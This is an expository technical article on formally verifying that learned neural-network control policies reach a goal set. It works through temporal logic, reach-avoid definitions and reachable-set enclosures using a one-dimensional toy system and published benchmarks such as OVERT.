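# Formal verification that a learned control policy reaches its goal

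## What is checked: a policy, a model and a goal set

A control policy is a rule that turns the current condition of a system into a command, such as steering and acceleration for a car or torque at the pivot of a pendulum. Control engineers long derived these rules from the equations of motion, but many now train a neural network instead, either by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) or by having the network copy an expert controller. Formally verifying such a network means proving that, in a model of the system, the network controls the system as required from every permitted starting condition. Often the requirement is to reach a goal, such as a parking bay for a car or a docking port for a spacecraft.

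Even if a network reaches its goal in every test run, it may fail from a start that nobody tried, and there are infinitely many of those because positions and speeds vary continuously. In *OVERT*, the paper on the verification method of the same name, Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) simulated a million runs for each of several benchmark systems, but only to judge the sets they had computed. They note that testing can find failures but cannot prove that there are none, and that rare catastrophic failures may take a clever search to find. Learned policies are a particular concern because, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, deep networks are hard to interpret and often generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data. An adversary can also mislead them with doctored inputs.

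### The closed loop

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. In a car benchmark that Sidrane and colleagues use, the state is the car's two position coordinates, heading and speed. A model f takes the current state x and a control input u and returns the next state, x' = f(x, u). The car's control input is an acceleration and a turning rate. At each step, its first position coordinate changes by 0.2 times the speed times the cosine of the heading, where 0.2 is the length of the time step.

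The policy c supplies that input from the state, u = c(x). Substituting it into the model gives

x' = f(x, c(x)),

which control engineers call the closed loop, because each command changes the state and the changed state determines the next command. From a start x₀ the closed loop produces a sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. That sequence is a trajectory. Some models allow several next states from the same state, for instance to represent gusts of wind, and then one start has many trajectories.

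Some tools verify a network by itself, for example by proving that every input within certain ranges leads to an output below some limit. Sidrane and colleagues note that Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so nobody expects a method that is fast on all such networks. Verifying the network alone also does not establish where the car goes over ten commands, because each command depends on where the previous one left the car. That requires analysing the closed loop of network and car.

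A claim that the system reaches its goal also needs an initial set, a goal set and a horizon. The initial set contains the states where a run may start, the goal set contains the states the system must reach, and the horizon T is the number of steps it has to get there. In the car benchmark, the first coordinate starts between 9.5 and 9.55 and the second between −4.5 and −4.45, with similarly narrow ranges for heading and speed. The goal is a small rectangle around the origin, from −0.6 to 0.6 in one direction and from −0.2 to 0.2 in the other, and the horizon is 10 steps. Manganaris and colleagues describe all verification of learned robot policies in this form, as showing that for all initial states in some set, the closed loop generates only trajectories that meet a stated requirement.

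### A small system to work with

A system with four dimensions and a few hundred neurons is too complex to check by hand, so a simpler example is useful. The state is a single number x, a position on a line. The control input u is a displacement, and the next position is x + u. Runs start anywhere in [2, 5], and the goal set is [0, 1].

Policy A always applies u = −1. From 3.5 it produces the positions 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and so on, which pass through the goal and out the other side.

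Policy B is a neural network, though a tiny one:

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It is the standard building block of the networks that verification tools handle best, because its graph consists of two straight pieces. Policy B has two ReLUs, and their combined behaviour depends only on where x lies.

| Position x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Control input u | Next position |
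|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x |
| from 0 to 1 | x | 0 | −x | 0 |
| above 1 | x | x − 1 | −1 | x − 1 |

Above 1 the network behaves the same as policy A. Once inside the goal, the system moves to 0 and stays there, so the run from 3.5 goes 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0. A network with two units needs a table with three rows. Each unit outputs either zero or its argument, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Many of these never occur, but a verification tool has to determine which ones do. The largest of the car networks has 300 units.

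### Always and at some step

Most of what people want to prove can be expressed with two operators from temporal logic, the logic of statements about time. Let P be a condition on the state. G P ("globally") means that P holds at every step in a given range, and F P ("finally" or "eventually") means that P holds at one or more steps in the range. Subscripts give the range. Sidrane and colleagues use the example of a pendulum at angle θ. G₁:₁₀(θ ≥ −5°) requires the angle to be at least −5° at all of the first ten steps, whereas F₁:₁₀(θ ≥ −5°) requires this at only one or more of them. For the small system, arrival within four steps is written F₁:₄(0 ≤ x ≤ 1).

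The operators are dual, which means that negation turns one into the other:

not F P = G not P, and not G P = F not P.

A run misses the goal if it is outside the goal set at every step, whereas a single bad step is enough to break a rule that must always hold.

This has a practical consequence. Since a G claim breaks at a single step, a checker can take the steps one at a time and ask of each whether any trajectory is in a bad state there. The same procedure gives the wrong answer for F. Under policy A, the run from 5 is outside the goal at steps 1, 2 and 3, with positions 4, 3 and 2. At step 4 it is at 1, inside the goal, but by then the run from 2 has gone on to −2. So at each of the four steps some trajectory is outside the goal, and yet F₁:₄(0 ≤ x ≤ 1) is true, because no single trajectory is outside at all four. Whoever wants to refute an F claim must follow one trajectory through the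 whole range. (F also leaves open whether all runs should arrive together and whether they should stay, and "reaches the goal" can mean either or neither.)

### Proof by refutation

Verification tools usually prove a claim by trying to satisfy its negation. For arrival within T steps, the negation is a list of constraints: x₀ lies in the initial set, each later state follows from the previous one under the closed loop, and x₁ to x_T all lie outside the goal. A program called a solver then determines whether any trajectory satisfies all of these constraints, which is known as a feasibility query. If one does, the solver returns SAT, for satisfiable, and gives the trajectory as a counterexample. If none does, it returns UNSAT, which proves the claim for every state in the initial set.

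The small system is the easiest place to see how a finite computation can cover infinitely many starts. Suppose that under policy A, with T = 4, some trajectory misses the goal. It starts at 2 or higher, so x₁ is at least 1, and because x₁ is outside the goal, it must be greater than 1. Then x₂ is greater than 0, and because it is also outside the goal, it must be greater than 1. The same reasoning applies to x₃ and x₄. But no run starts above 5, so x₄ is at most 5 − 4 = 1, which is a contradiction. The query is therefore UNSAT, and every run arrives within four steps. The proof uses only the bounds 2 and 5 on the starting position, so it covers every start. It also works for policy B, which applies the same u = −1 at every position above 1.

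With T = 3 the query is SAT, because the run from 5 visits 4, 3 and 2, none of which is in the goal.

Searching only for a counterexample is a separate field called falsification. Manganaris and colleagues observe that it differs logically from verification by a single negation, but is much easier because the search may skip most of the initial set. Falsification therefore scales to more realistic robots, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the policy always reaches its goal.

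### Why UNSAT survives approximation

Real models contain sines, products and other curved functions, but most solvers built for ReLU networks accept only piecewise-linear constraints. The usual solution is to loosen the model. Sidrane and colleagues replace each equation v = sin(x) with the requirement that v lie between piecewise-linear lower and upper bounds. The loosened model allows every trajectory of the exact model and some others, so the set of states it can visit contains the set the exact model can visit. Such a containing set is called an outer approximation.

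If no trajectory in this larger family misses the goal, none in the exact model does either, so an UNSAT answer also holds for the exact model. A SAT answer may not, because the trajectory the solver returns may be possible only in the loosened model. Such a trajectory is a spurious counterexample.

Policy A shows both cases. Each of its steps lowers the position by exactly 1. Suppose a tool uses a looser model in which each step lowers the position by an amount between 0.9 and 1 that may vary from step to step.

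- For T = 3 the solver might return 5, 4.1, 3.2, 2.3. Rerunning the start 5 in the exact model gives 4, 3, 2, which also misses. The claim is false.
- For T = 4 it might return 5, 4.1, 3.2, 2.3, 1.4. The exact run from 5 is at 1 by step 4, so this counterexample is spurious, and the claim is in fact true.
- For T = 5 the query is UNSAT. Even the slowest run from 5 has come down to 0.5 by then, and with steps no longer than 1 no run can jump across a goal that is 1 wide. Since the loosened model has no failing run, every exact run arrives within five steps.

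The looser model is less precise by one step, giving a proof for five steps where four would have been enough. Rerunning the start in the exact model, which Sidrane and colleagues also suggest, takes little compute. If the exact run misses the goal, the claim is false, but if it reaches the goal, the claim remains open because some other start may still fail.

Tighter bounds produce fewer spurious counterexamples but need more segments, which makes each query larger. In their experiments, Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments to keep the relative error under 2%. The tightness of the bounds affects only how often a proof succeeds, while its validity depends on the bounds being on the correct sides of the function. A model fitted to data isn't guaranteed to bound the function, since it may be too permissive in one place and too restrictive in another. Sidrane and colleagues stress that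 finding no counterexamples in such a model supports no sound claim about the original system.

### Safety, liveness and deadlines

Computer scientists have long distinguished between what Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called safety and liveness properties. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that a program never stops with a wrong answer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that the program eventually stops. Lamport added that the techniques for proving the two are quite different.

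*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives formal definitions of safety and liveness. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be extended to a run that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider also identified how each kind is proved. Proving safety requires an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while proving liveness requires a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall forever. The requirement "enter the goal without first entering the avoid set", where the avoid set holds states the system must never enter, combines the two. It has the same form as an example in the paper that is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property but is itself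 neither.

Arrival with no time limit is a liveness property. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, uses the formula "eventually x = 3", which no finite run can violate because a state in which x is 3 can always be appended. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, write that observing a finite stretch of a run can falsify a property "always for safety, never for liveness". If a third policy for the small system applied u = 0 everywhere, an observer who had watched the position sit at 5 for a thousand steps would not have refuted eventual arrival. Someone with the model could refute it at once, because the state after 5 is 5 again, so the whole infinite run is known, and that infinite run is the counterexample.

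A deadline of T steps turns reaching the goal into a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a run that is outside the goal at every step from 1 to T has failed, and nothing it does later can help. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed more generally that a response due within a fixed time has many of the characteristics of safety, although a response due "eventually" is a textbook case of liveness. The deadline is why a solver can handle F₁:₄ with a finite list of constraints, which it cannot do for an unlimited F. Papers on learned controllers tend to use "safety" and "liveness" more loosely. Sidrane and colleagues, for instance, reserve "safety" for G properties and call F properties "goal-reaching", whether or not they have a deadline.

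According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, a paper on temporal logic, designers tend to read "eventually" as "within k steps" for a k they have not fixed, and often find a system unacceptable if nobody can bound the wait. Once k is fixed, however, a counterexample shows only that a run misses the deadline, not that it never reaches the goal. The run from 5 under policy A, for example, misses a deadline of three steps but reaches the goal at the fourth.

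## Stating exactly what reaching the goal means

"Every run reaches the goal within T steps" can be written as several different formulas, and the same policy may satisfy one and violate another. A solver checks only the formula it is given, so an engineer first has to decide whether all runs must reach the goal at the same step, whether they must stay there, what they must avoid on the way, and which initial states the claim covers.

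### Three strengths of arrival

Let Start be the initial set and Goal the goal set. Let next(x, t) be the set of states the closed loop can occupy exactly t steps after state x. This set contains a single state if the model is deterministic. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and ⊆ means "lies entirely within". Arrival within T steps can mean any of the following.

- Arrival at a common step: ∃ t ≤ T ∀ x ∈ Start: next(x, t) ⊆ Goal. There is one step at which all trajectories from all starts are in the goal.
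- Arrival at a step fixed by the start: ∀ x ∈ Start ∃ t ≤ T: next(x, t) ⊆ Goal. Each start has its own step at which all its trajectories are in the goal.
- Arrival on every trajectory: for every trajectory x₀, x₁, …, x_T with x₀ ∈ Start, ∃ t ≤ T: x_t ∈ Goal. Each trajectory enters the goal at some step of its own, which is the ordinary meaning of "eventually" with a deadline added.

Each claim implies the one below it. If one step works for all starts, it works for each start. If all trajectories from a start are in the goal at step t, each has entered the goal by step t.

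Neither implication holds in reverse. Under policy A, which lowers the position by 1 at every step, the runs from [2, 5] fill the interval [2 − t, 5 − t] at step t. That interval is always three units wide and the goal [0, 1] is one unit wide, so the runs are never all in the goal at the same step. Every run still reaches the goal, at a step that depends on where it starts. The run from 2 is in the goal at step 1, the run from 3.5 at step 3 and the run from 5 at step 4.

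The two weaker claims can differ only in a model where one start has several trajectories. Suppose that all runs start at 3 and that a gust may halve any of policy A's steps from 1 to 0.5. After t steps, the position may be as low as 3 − t, with no gusts, or as high as 3 − t/2, with a gust at every step. The slowest run stays above 1 until step 4, and by then the fastest run has passed 0, so there is no step at which all the possible positions are in the goal. But every trajectory enters the goal at some step, since even the slowest run is at 1 by step 4 and no step can jump across the goal.

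| System | Common step | Step fixed by the start | Every trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy B from [2, 5] | yes, step 4 | yes | yes |
| Policy A from [2, 5] | no | yes | yes |
| Policy A with gusts, from 3 | no | no | yes |

Policy B, the small neural network, satisfies the strongest claim because trajectories that reach 0 early stay there until the rest arrive. At step 4 its trajectories fill [0, 1], and at step 5 they are all at 0. If no trajectory can leave the goal after entering it, the three claims are equivalent, since every trajectory that arrives by step T is still there at step T. In a deterministic model the two weaker claims are equivalent because each start has only one trajectory.

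The distinction matters when a proof fails. The usual test on reachable sets checks whether there is a single step at which all possible states lie inside the goal. Policy A fails this test because it has no such step, even though all its runs reach the goal.

### Published definitions

Papers on this subject use different strengths, sometimes side by side. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine a computation forwards from the initial set with one backwards from the goal, and they give a definition of reaching for each direction. Their forward definition, property 4a, is

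∀ x ∈ Start ∃ t ∈ {0, …, T}: next(x, t) ⊆ Goal,

which is arrival at a step fixed by the start. Their backward definition, property 5a, uses the must-reach set, the set of states from which every outcome is in the goal after exactly t steps:

∃ t ∈ {0, …, T}: Start ⊆ must-reach(Goal, t).

This is arrival at a common step, since a single t has to serve the whole initial set.

Properties 4a and 5a both ensure that every trajectory from the initial set eventually reaches the goal, and Akinwande and colleagues explain them in those same words. But the two properties are not equivalent. Under policy A, the must-reach set of [0, 1] for t steps is [t, t + 1], which is only one unit wide, so it can never contain [2, 5]. With T = 4, property 4a is therefore true and property 5a is false. With gusts and a start at 3, both are false even though every trajectory reaches the goal.

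The paper also has a forward and a backward property for avoiding unsafe states, 4b and 5b. Property 4b requires that no state reachable at any step is unsafe, and property 5b requires that no start can lead to an unsafe state after any number of steps. The two are equivalent because both cover every start and every step, and the order of two "for every" conditions doesn't matter. Order does matter when "for every" is combined with "there is", because "for every start there is a step" allows a different step for each start, while "there is a step that works for every start" requires the same step for all of them.

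Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, set a stricter condition than a common step. They fix the final step N in advance and require all possible states at that step to be in the goal, so entering the goal earlier and then leaving does not count. If policy A starts from the narrower interval [2, 2.5], all runs are in [0, 0.5] at step 2, so step 2 is a common step. With N = 4, however, this form of the claim is false because the runs are in [−2, −1.5] at that step.

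### Passing through the goal or staying in it

None of the three strengths restricts what happens after the system reaches the goal. Under policy A, the run from 2 goes to 1, 0, −1 and then −2, and it still counts as reaching the goal. If the state were a spacecraft's distance from a docking port, the proof would cover a craft that flies past the port.

The stronger requirement, reach-and-stay, is that each trajectory must be in the goal at every step from some point no later than the deadline. In temporal logic this is F G (x ∈ Goal), or "eventually always". Reversing the operators gives G F (x ∈ Goal), or "always eventually", which only requires the system to keep returning to the goal. Manganaris and colleagues use that pattern for a robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, and so has to leave each one to visit the other. A position that alternates forever between 0.5 and 1.5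 satisfies G F for the goal [0, 1] but violates F G.

We can prove reach-and-stay by proving arrival and checking, for a single step, that every possible successor of every state in the goal is also in the goal. If so, a trajectory that enters the goal can never leave. Policy B passes this check because it sends all of [0, 1] to 0, while policy A fails because it sends 0.5 to −0.5. If the whole goal fails the check, a smaller set inside it may pass, and proving arrival in that set is then enough.

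Bounding the speed at arrival is a partial substitute. Sidrane and colleagues use a rectangle of positions as the car's goal, so a car that crosses it at full speed has arrived. In a similar benchmark, which they call the Unicycle, Akinwande and colleagues also require the heading and speed to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. That rules out a fast crossing but does not prove that the car parks. At a speed of 0.5, a car can cross this goal, which is one unit wide, in about ten steps of 0.2 time units each.

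Checking only the final step can also miss the purpose of a task. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) includes the CartPole benchmark, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole for as long as possible. The condition covers only the pole's angle at step T, with a tolerance of π/15, or 12 degrees. A run in which the pole tipped further than that and swung back by step T would satisfy it, so a proof would not establish that the pole stayed balanced. The printed formula also requires the angle to be at least the tolerance, whereas the text calls for at most. This is presumably a misprint, but a solver given the printed formula would try to prove that the pole had tipped over.

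### Avoiding something on the way

A reach-avoid property requires the system to enter the goal without first entering the avoid set. In temporal logic, this is written with the operator U ("until") as (x ∉ Avoid) U (x ∈ Goal). Manganaris and colleagues define U as requiring one condition to hold at all times until another becomes true. With a deadline T, each trajectory must be in the goal at some step t ≤ T and outside the avoid set at every step before t.

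Akinwande et al. and Everett et al. use a stricter version, in which the system must stay outside the avoid set for the whole horizon, even after it reaches the goal. Everett et al. allow a different avoid set at each step, which can represent a moving obstacle.

Suppose the small system has a wall beyond the goal, so the avoid set is [−2, −1]. Under policy A, every run enters [0, 1] before reaching the wall, so the "until" version holds with T = 4. The stricter version fails because the run from 2 is at −1 by step 3. Which version is right depends on what happens at arrival. If a latch catches the spacecraft at the port and the run ends there, "until" is enough. If the policy keeps firing the thrusters, the spacecraft could touch the port, then hit the hull, and still satisfy the "until" version.

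A proof is of little use if its formula leaves out either the goal or the obstacle. If the formula includes only the goal, policy A passes even with an obstacle at [2.4, 2.6], where the run from 3.5 lands at its first step, on 2.5. If the formula includes only the obstacle, a policy that applies u = 0 everywhere passes from any start outside the obstacle, because it never moves.

### "Can arrive" and "must arrive"

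"The goal is reachable" is ambiguous. It can mean that the system reaches the goal from every start under every possible disturbance, or only that it can reach the goal from some start under favorable conditions. Suppose a gust may cancel a step of policy A, so that each step lowers the position by either 1 or 0. Starting from 3, the system can be in the goal at step 2, but if gusts cancel every step, it stays at 3 and never reaches the goal.

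Akinwande and colleagues separate the two meanings by adding a may-reach set to the must-reach set. The may-reach set contains the states from which at least one outcome after t steps is in the target, next(x, t) ∩ Target ≠ ∅. In the example, state 3 is in the goal's two-step may-reach set but not in its must-reach set. Goals require the must-reach set, while avoid sets require the may-reach set, because a starting state is unacceptable if even one of its outcomes is a collision.

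It is easy to use the wrong set. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and shorter paper, defines only a must-type set and uses it for both goals and avoid sets. Read literally, its avoid condition allows a start from which one gust leads to a collision, as long as another gust does not. The longer paper defines a separate set for each purpose.

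An engineer can also prove "can arrive" by accident. If they ask the solver for a trajectory that ends in the goal and get SAT, at least one trajectory from one start arrives, provided the model is exact. This is a useful check that the goal is attainable, but every other start may fail. To cover all starts, the engineer needs UNSAT when asking for a trajectory that ends outside the goal. Overlap between a computed reachable set and the goal is also weak evidence. Sidrane and colleagues treat partial overlap as inconclusive, and if the set is an outer approximation, the overlap may contain no states that the system can actually reach.

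Control theory uses "can" in yet another sense. Akinwande and colleagues note that backward reachability traditionally concerns the states from which a system can be driven into a target, meaning that some choice of commands would take it there. This does not prove that the trained network issues those commands. In the small system, the command u = 1 leads from −1 directly back into the goal, but Policy A applies u = −1 there and moves to −2.

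### Choosing the initial set, the goal and the deadline

If every trajectory reaches the goal by the deadline, that remains true with a smaller initial set, a larger goal or a later deadline. These changes are therefore the easy ways to turn a failed proof into a successful one, but each weakens the claim being proved.

#### The initial set

The initial set should contain every state in which the policy may take over, in all coordinates and not just position. Published benchmarks often use much narrower sets. In the MountainCar benchmark of Chang and colleagues, an underpowered car has to climb a hill to position 0.5, starting between −0.11 and −0.1 with a velocity of exactly zero. A proof for that set does not cover a car that starts at −0.12 or is already rolling slightly.

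An initial set that is too large makes the claim false because of a few states from which the policy doesn't reach the goal in time. Under policy A, the run from 5.5 is still at 1.5 at step 4, so extending the initial set to [2, 5.5] makes the four-step claim false for the whole set. An empty initial set is worse, because it makes every claim true. If someone types the bounds in the wrong order, as 5 ≤ x ≤ 2, no trajectory satisfies the constraints and the solver returns UNSAT whatever the policy does. Checking first that the solver can find a state in the initial set catches this error.

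The definition must also cover runs that start inside the goal. Akinwande and colleagues count steps from 0, so such a run has reached the goal before the policy acts, whereas Sidrane and colleagues count from 1. Under policy A, a run from 0.5 starts in the goal, moves to −0.5 at step 1 and never returns to the goal, so it passes only if the count starts at 0.

#### The goal

Every state in the goal set has to be acceptable as an arrival, because the proof may count a run as successful when it has reached only the least acceptable one. For example, policy A's runs fill exactly [0, 3] at step 2, so enlarging the goal from [0, 1] to [0, 3] gives them a common step, when all of them are in the goal. But the run from 5 is at 3 at that step, so if the docking port is at [0, 1], that run has not reached it.

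Shrinking the goal makes the claim stronger and may make it false however long the deadline is. If the goal is [0, 0.5], policy A moves the system from 2.7 to 1.7, 0.7 and then −0.3, skipping the goal. Policy B reaches even a goal consisting of the single point 0 if the deadline is five steps. The definitions cover only the sampled steps, so a system that crosses the goal between two steps does not count as reaching it.

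Researchers also choose where to put the goal. Akinwande and colleagues start their Unicycle from the same ranges as Sidrane and colleagues start their car, but they use different networks and centre the goal on (2, 2). Their avoid set, a small square around the origin, lies inside the rectangle of positions that Sidrane and colleagues use as the goal.

#### The deadline

A rough calculation of distance and speed shows whether a deadline is plausible. In Sidrane and colleagues' benchmark, the car starts about 9.9 units from the nearest corner of the goal and has ten steps of 0.2, or 2 units of time, to get there. It would have to average a speed of about 4.9, but it starts at 1.5. The reachable sets they computed for their largest network never touched the goal, and the solver found real counterexamples for all three networks. They note that finding these was trivial because every trajectory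 from the initial set was a counterexample. The result shows that the cars miss a ten-step deadline, but not whether they would arrive later. The Unicycle has about 9.2 units to cover in 50 steps, or 10 units of time, so an average speed of 0.92 is enough.

A later deadline lets a policy waste more time, and with it fuel or battery charge. A policy that wanders for forty steps before turning towards the goal can still meet a deadline of fifty. The deadline should therefore come from the task, and it should be set in real time before anyone converts it into steps. If an engineer halves the time step to make the model more accurate but leaves T unchanged, the real deadline also halves.

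Moving the deadline later does not always weaken the claim. If the system must avoid something throughout the horizon, a longer horizon adds steps at which it can fail. With the wall at [−2, −1], the run from 5 under policy A satisfies the strict reach-avoid property for T = 4, when it is at 1, and violates it for T = 6, when it is at −1. If the definition instead requires the system to be in the goal at a fixed final step N, as Everett and colleagues' does, a proof for N does not prove the property for N + 1. The same run is in the goal at steps 4 and 5 but not at step 6.

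## Computing reachable sets forward and testing whether they lie in the goal

A direct way to prove that the system reaches its goal is to compute its reachable set at each step and compare that set with the goal. The reachable set at step t contains every state the closed loop can occupy at that step after starting anywhere in the initial set. With a neural network and nonlinear dynamics, computing this set exactly takes too long, so tools compute an enclosure, an outer approximation that is often a box. They enclose the states possible after one step, use that enclosure as the starting set for the next step, and repeat until the deadline.

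### What each comparison proves

Comparing one enclosure with the goal gives one of three verdicts.

- Containment: the enclosure lies entirely inside the goal. The true reachable set is smaller still, so every trajectory is in the goal at that step.
- Empty intersection: the enclosure and the goal have no state in common, so no trajectory is in the goal at that step. If this happens at every step up to the deadline, every trajectory misses the goal and the claim is false.
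- Partial overlap: this decides nothing. The system may be unable to reach the part of the enclosure outside the goal, or some trajectories may really be there and arrive at another step, or never.

Policy B, the two-unit network, lowers any position above 1 by 1, sends positions from 0 to 1 to 0, and leaves negative positions where they are. Suppose a tool widens the result of each step by 0.1 at each end. From [2, 5], the exact result is [1, 4], but the tool returns [0.9, 4.1] and applies the next step to that wider interval. From step 2 on, the tool's intervals extend below 0 and cannot fit in the goal [0, 1], so this example uses the goal [−0.5, 1] instead.

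| Step | True reachable set | Enclosure | Verdict for the goal [−0.5, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [2, 5] | [2, 5] | empty intersection |
| 1 | [1, 4] | [0.9, 4.1] | partial overlap |
| 2 | [0, 3] | [−0.1, 3.2] | partial overlap |
| 3 | [0, 2] | [−0.2, 2.3] | partial overlap |
| 4 | [0, 1] | [−0.3, 1.4] | partial overlap |
| 5 | 0 | [−0.4, 0.5] | containment |
| 6 | 0 | [−0.5, 0.1] | containment |
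| 7 | 0 | [−0.6, 0.1] | partial overlap |

All runs are in the goal at step 4, but the enclosure still extends to 1.4, so the proof doesn't succeed until step 5. At step 7 the enclosure extends outside the goal again, at the lower end, although the system has been resting at 0 since step 5. Policy B does nothing below 0, so an error there never shrinks and each step adds another 0.1. If the policy halved negative positions, the lower end would never fall below −0.2 and every later enclosure would also lie in the goal.

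A tool that checked only step 7 would therefore fail to prove a true claim. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) checks only the final step, because its definition requires the system to be in the goal at that step. If the system only has to arrive by the deadline, the tool should check every step and stop at the first one whose reachable set lies entirely inside the goal.

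An avoidance proof must show that the enclosure of the reachable set doesn't intersect the avoid set at any step, so a single loose enclosure can make the proof fail. A goal proof needs the enclosure to lie inside the goal at only one step, but that enclosure has to be small. A box a hundred units wide may be well clear of a distant obstacle, but it can't fit inside a goal one unit wide.

The number of steps to check in a reach-avoid proof depends on how reach-avoid is defined. If the system has to avoid the wall at [−2, −1] only until it reaches the goal, the first five enclosures prove the claim for policy B. If it has to avoid the wall throughout the horizon, the proof fails for any horizon of 11 steps or more, because the lower end of the enclosure reaches −1 at step 11.

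### Passing a set through the network

The simplest way to enclose a network's output is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. For positions x in [2, 5], policy B's first unit outputs between 2 and 5 and its second between 1 and 4. The command is the second output minus the first, so interval arithmetic bounds it between 1 − 5 = −4 and 4 − 2 = 2. Adding the position gives [−2, 7] for the next step, but the true set is [1, 4]. The interval is too wide because the calculation ignores that both units receive the same x. The lower bound of −4, for example, combines the first unit's output at x = 5 with the second unit's output at x = 2.

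Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by keeping each bound as a formula in x. Verifiers in the CROWN family work this way, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the method for control problems. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and h. If this range lies on one side of zero, the ReLU is a single straight piece. If the range includes both signs, two straight lines bound the ReLU:

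αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

On [2, 5], both of policy B's units have positive inputs, so the command is −x + (x − 1) = −1. The next position is x − 1, so the method returns exactly [1, 4].

On [0, 3] the second unit's input ranges from −1 to 2, so the method needs the two lines. The first unit returns x, which cancels the current position, so the next position equals the second unit's output. This output lies between α(x − 1) and 2x/3. With α = 0 the enclosure is [0, 2], which is exact, while α = 1 gives [−1, 2]. Every α in the permitted range gives a valid enclosure, so a tool can search for the tightest one.

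In a larger network, the calculation starts at the output and works back to the input. For an upper bound, the tool replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the input variables remain. The largest value of a linear formula over a box is at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

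OVERT, the method of Sidrane and colleagues, uses mixed-integer optimisation instead. It gives each ReLU a 0-or-1 variable that indicates which of its two linear pieces applies. The solver then minimises and maximises each state coordinate, which takes 2n optimisation problems for n coordinates and produces a box. This treats the network exactly and approximates only the nonlinear dynamics, but the solving time can grow quickly with the number of ReLUs. Because a numerical solver may stop slightly short of the true minimum or maximum, OVERT builds the box from the solver's guaranteed bounds rather than the best values it has found.

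### Keeping the network and the dynamics together

Tight bounds on the network's output help little unless the tool also keeps track of which commands go with which states. Everett and colleagues substitute linear bounds on the command, written in terms of the measured state, into the equation for the next state. They reject the alternative of computing the range of possible commands and applying both extremes at every state as too conservative, because a network would hardly ever issue both extreme commands in the same state.

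For linear dynamics, finding the extreme next states then becomes a linear program, one of the easiest kinds of optimisation problem. The resulting sets are looser than those from semidefinite programming, the state-of-the-art method at the time, but much faster to compute. Some of the time saved can be used to split the initial set, which makes the resulting sets tighter than the semidefinite ones. Together, linear programming and splitting reduced the conservatism by a factor of 5 in 1/150 of the computing time. Everett and colleagues had reported a factor of 10 in half the time in an earlier version of the work.

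To handle nonlinear dynamics, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) represents the state with a richer formula called a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the remaining error. Shen and Chou restrict the polynomial to linear or nearly linear terms, so its size grows only with the square of the number of state variables. Their tool passes the linear part directly to CROWN-style bounds on the network and back, without reducing it to plain intervals. They tested it on systems with up to 72 dimensions. The tool is mainly meant for training and planning rather than proving that a policy reaches its goal, and they note that errors can still accumulate over long horizons.

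### Wrapping, and several steps at once

Boxes lose precision whenever the dynamics rotate the set. Suppose a state has two coordinates and each step rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin. The initial set is a square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. After one step the true set is a square standing on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. If the tool rotates that whole box at the next step, the new box is wider by √2 again. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect.

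The remedy is to draw boxes less often. Sidrane and colleagues distinguish three ways of computing the sets:

- Concrete computation draws a box after every step and starts afresh from it. Each problem covers one step and is quick to solve, but the looseness compounds.
- Symbolic computation keeps the equations that link all the steps and draws a box only at the last one. In the rotation example, the eight equations combine to x₈ = x₀, so the final box is exact. However, each extra step adds about as many constraints as the one before, and long horizons become too expensive.
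- Hybrid computation draws a new box every few steps and uses the linked equations in between. If the tool draws boxes at steps 3, 6 and 8 of the rotation, the last is twice as wide as the true set instead of 16 times.

OVERT uses the hybrid approach. It still needs a one-step box at every step, because it can only bound a sine or a product over a given range of the variables. The multi-step problem uses those bounds but starts from the last box that the tool fixed as a new starting set.

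How much this helps depends on the system. For an adaptive cruise control benchmark, Sidrane and colleagues found the hybrid sets only modestly tighter than the one-step sets, which they attribute to the closed loop itself.

### What OVERT's sets decided in 2021

With hybrid sets, OVERT proved a property of a pendulum benchmark that it could not prove with one-step sets alone. The pendulum starts at an angle of 1 to 1.2 radians and must stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps. OVERT solved multi-step problems at steps 10, 20 and 25 and proved the property in 99 seconds. Because this is an "always" property, the result is evidence about the quality of the sets, not about whether the pendulum reaches a goal.

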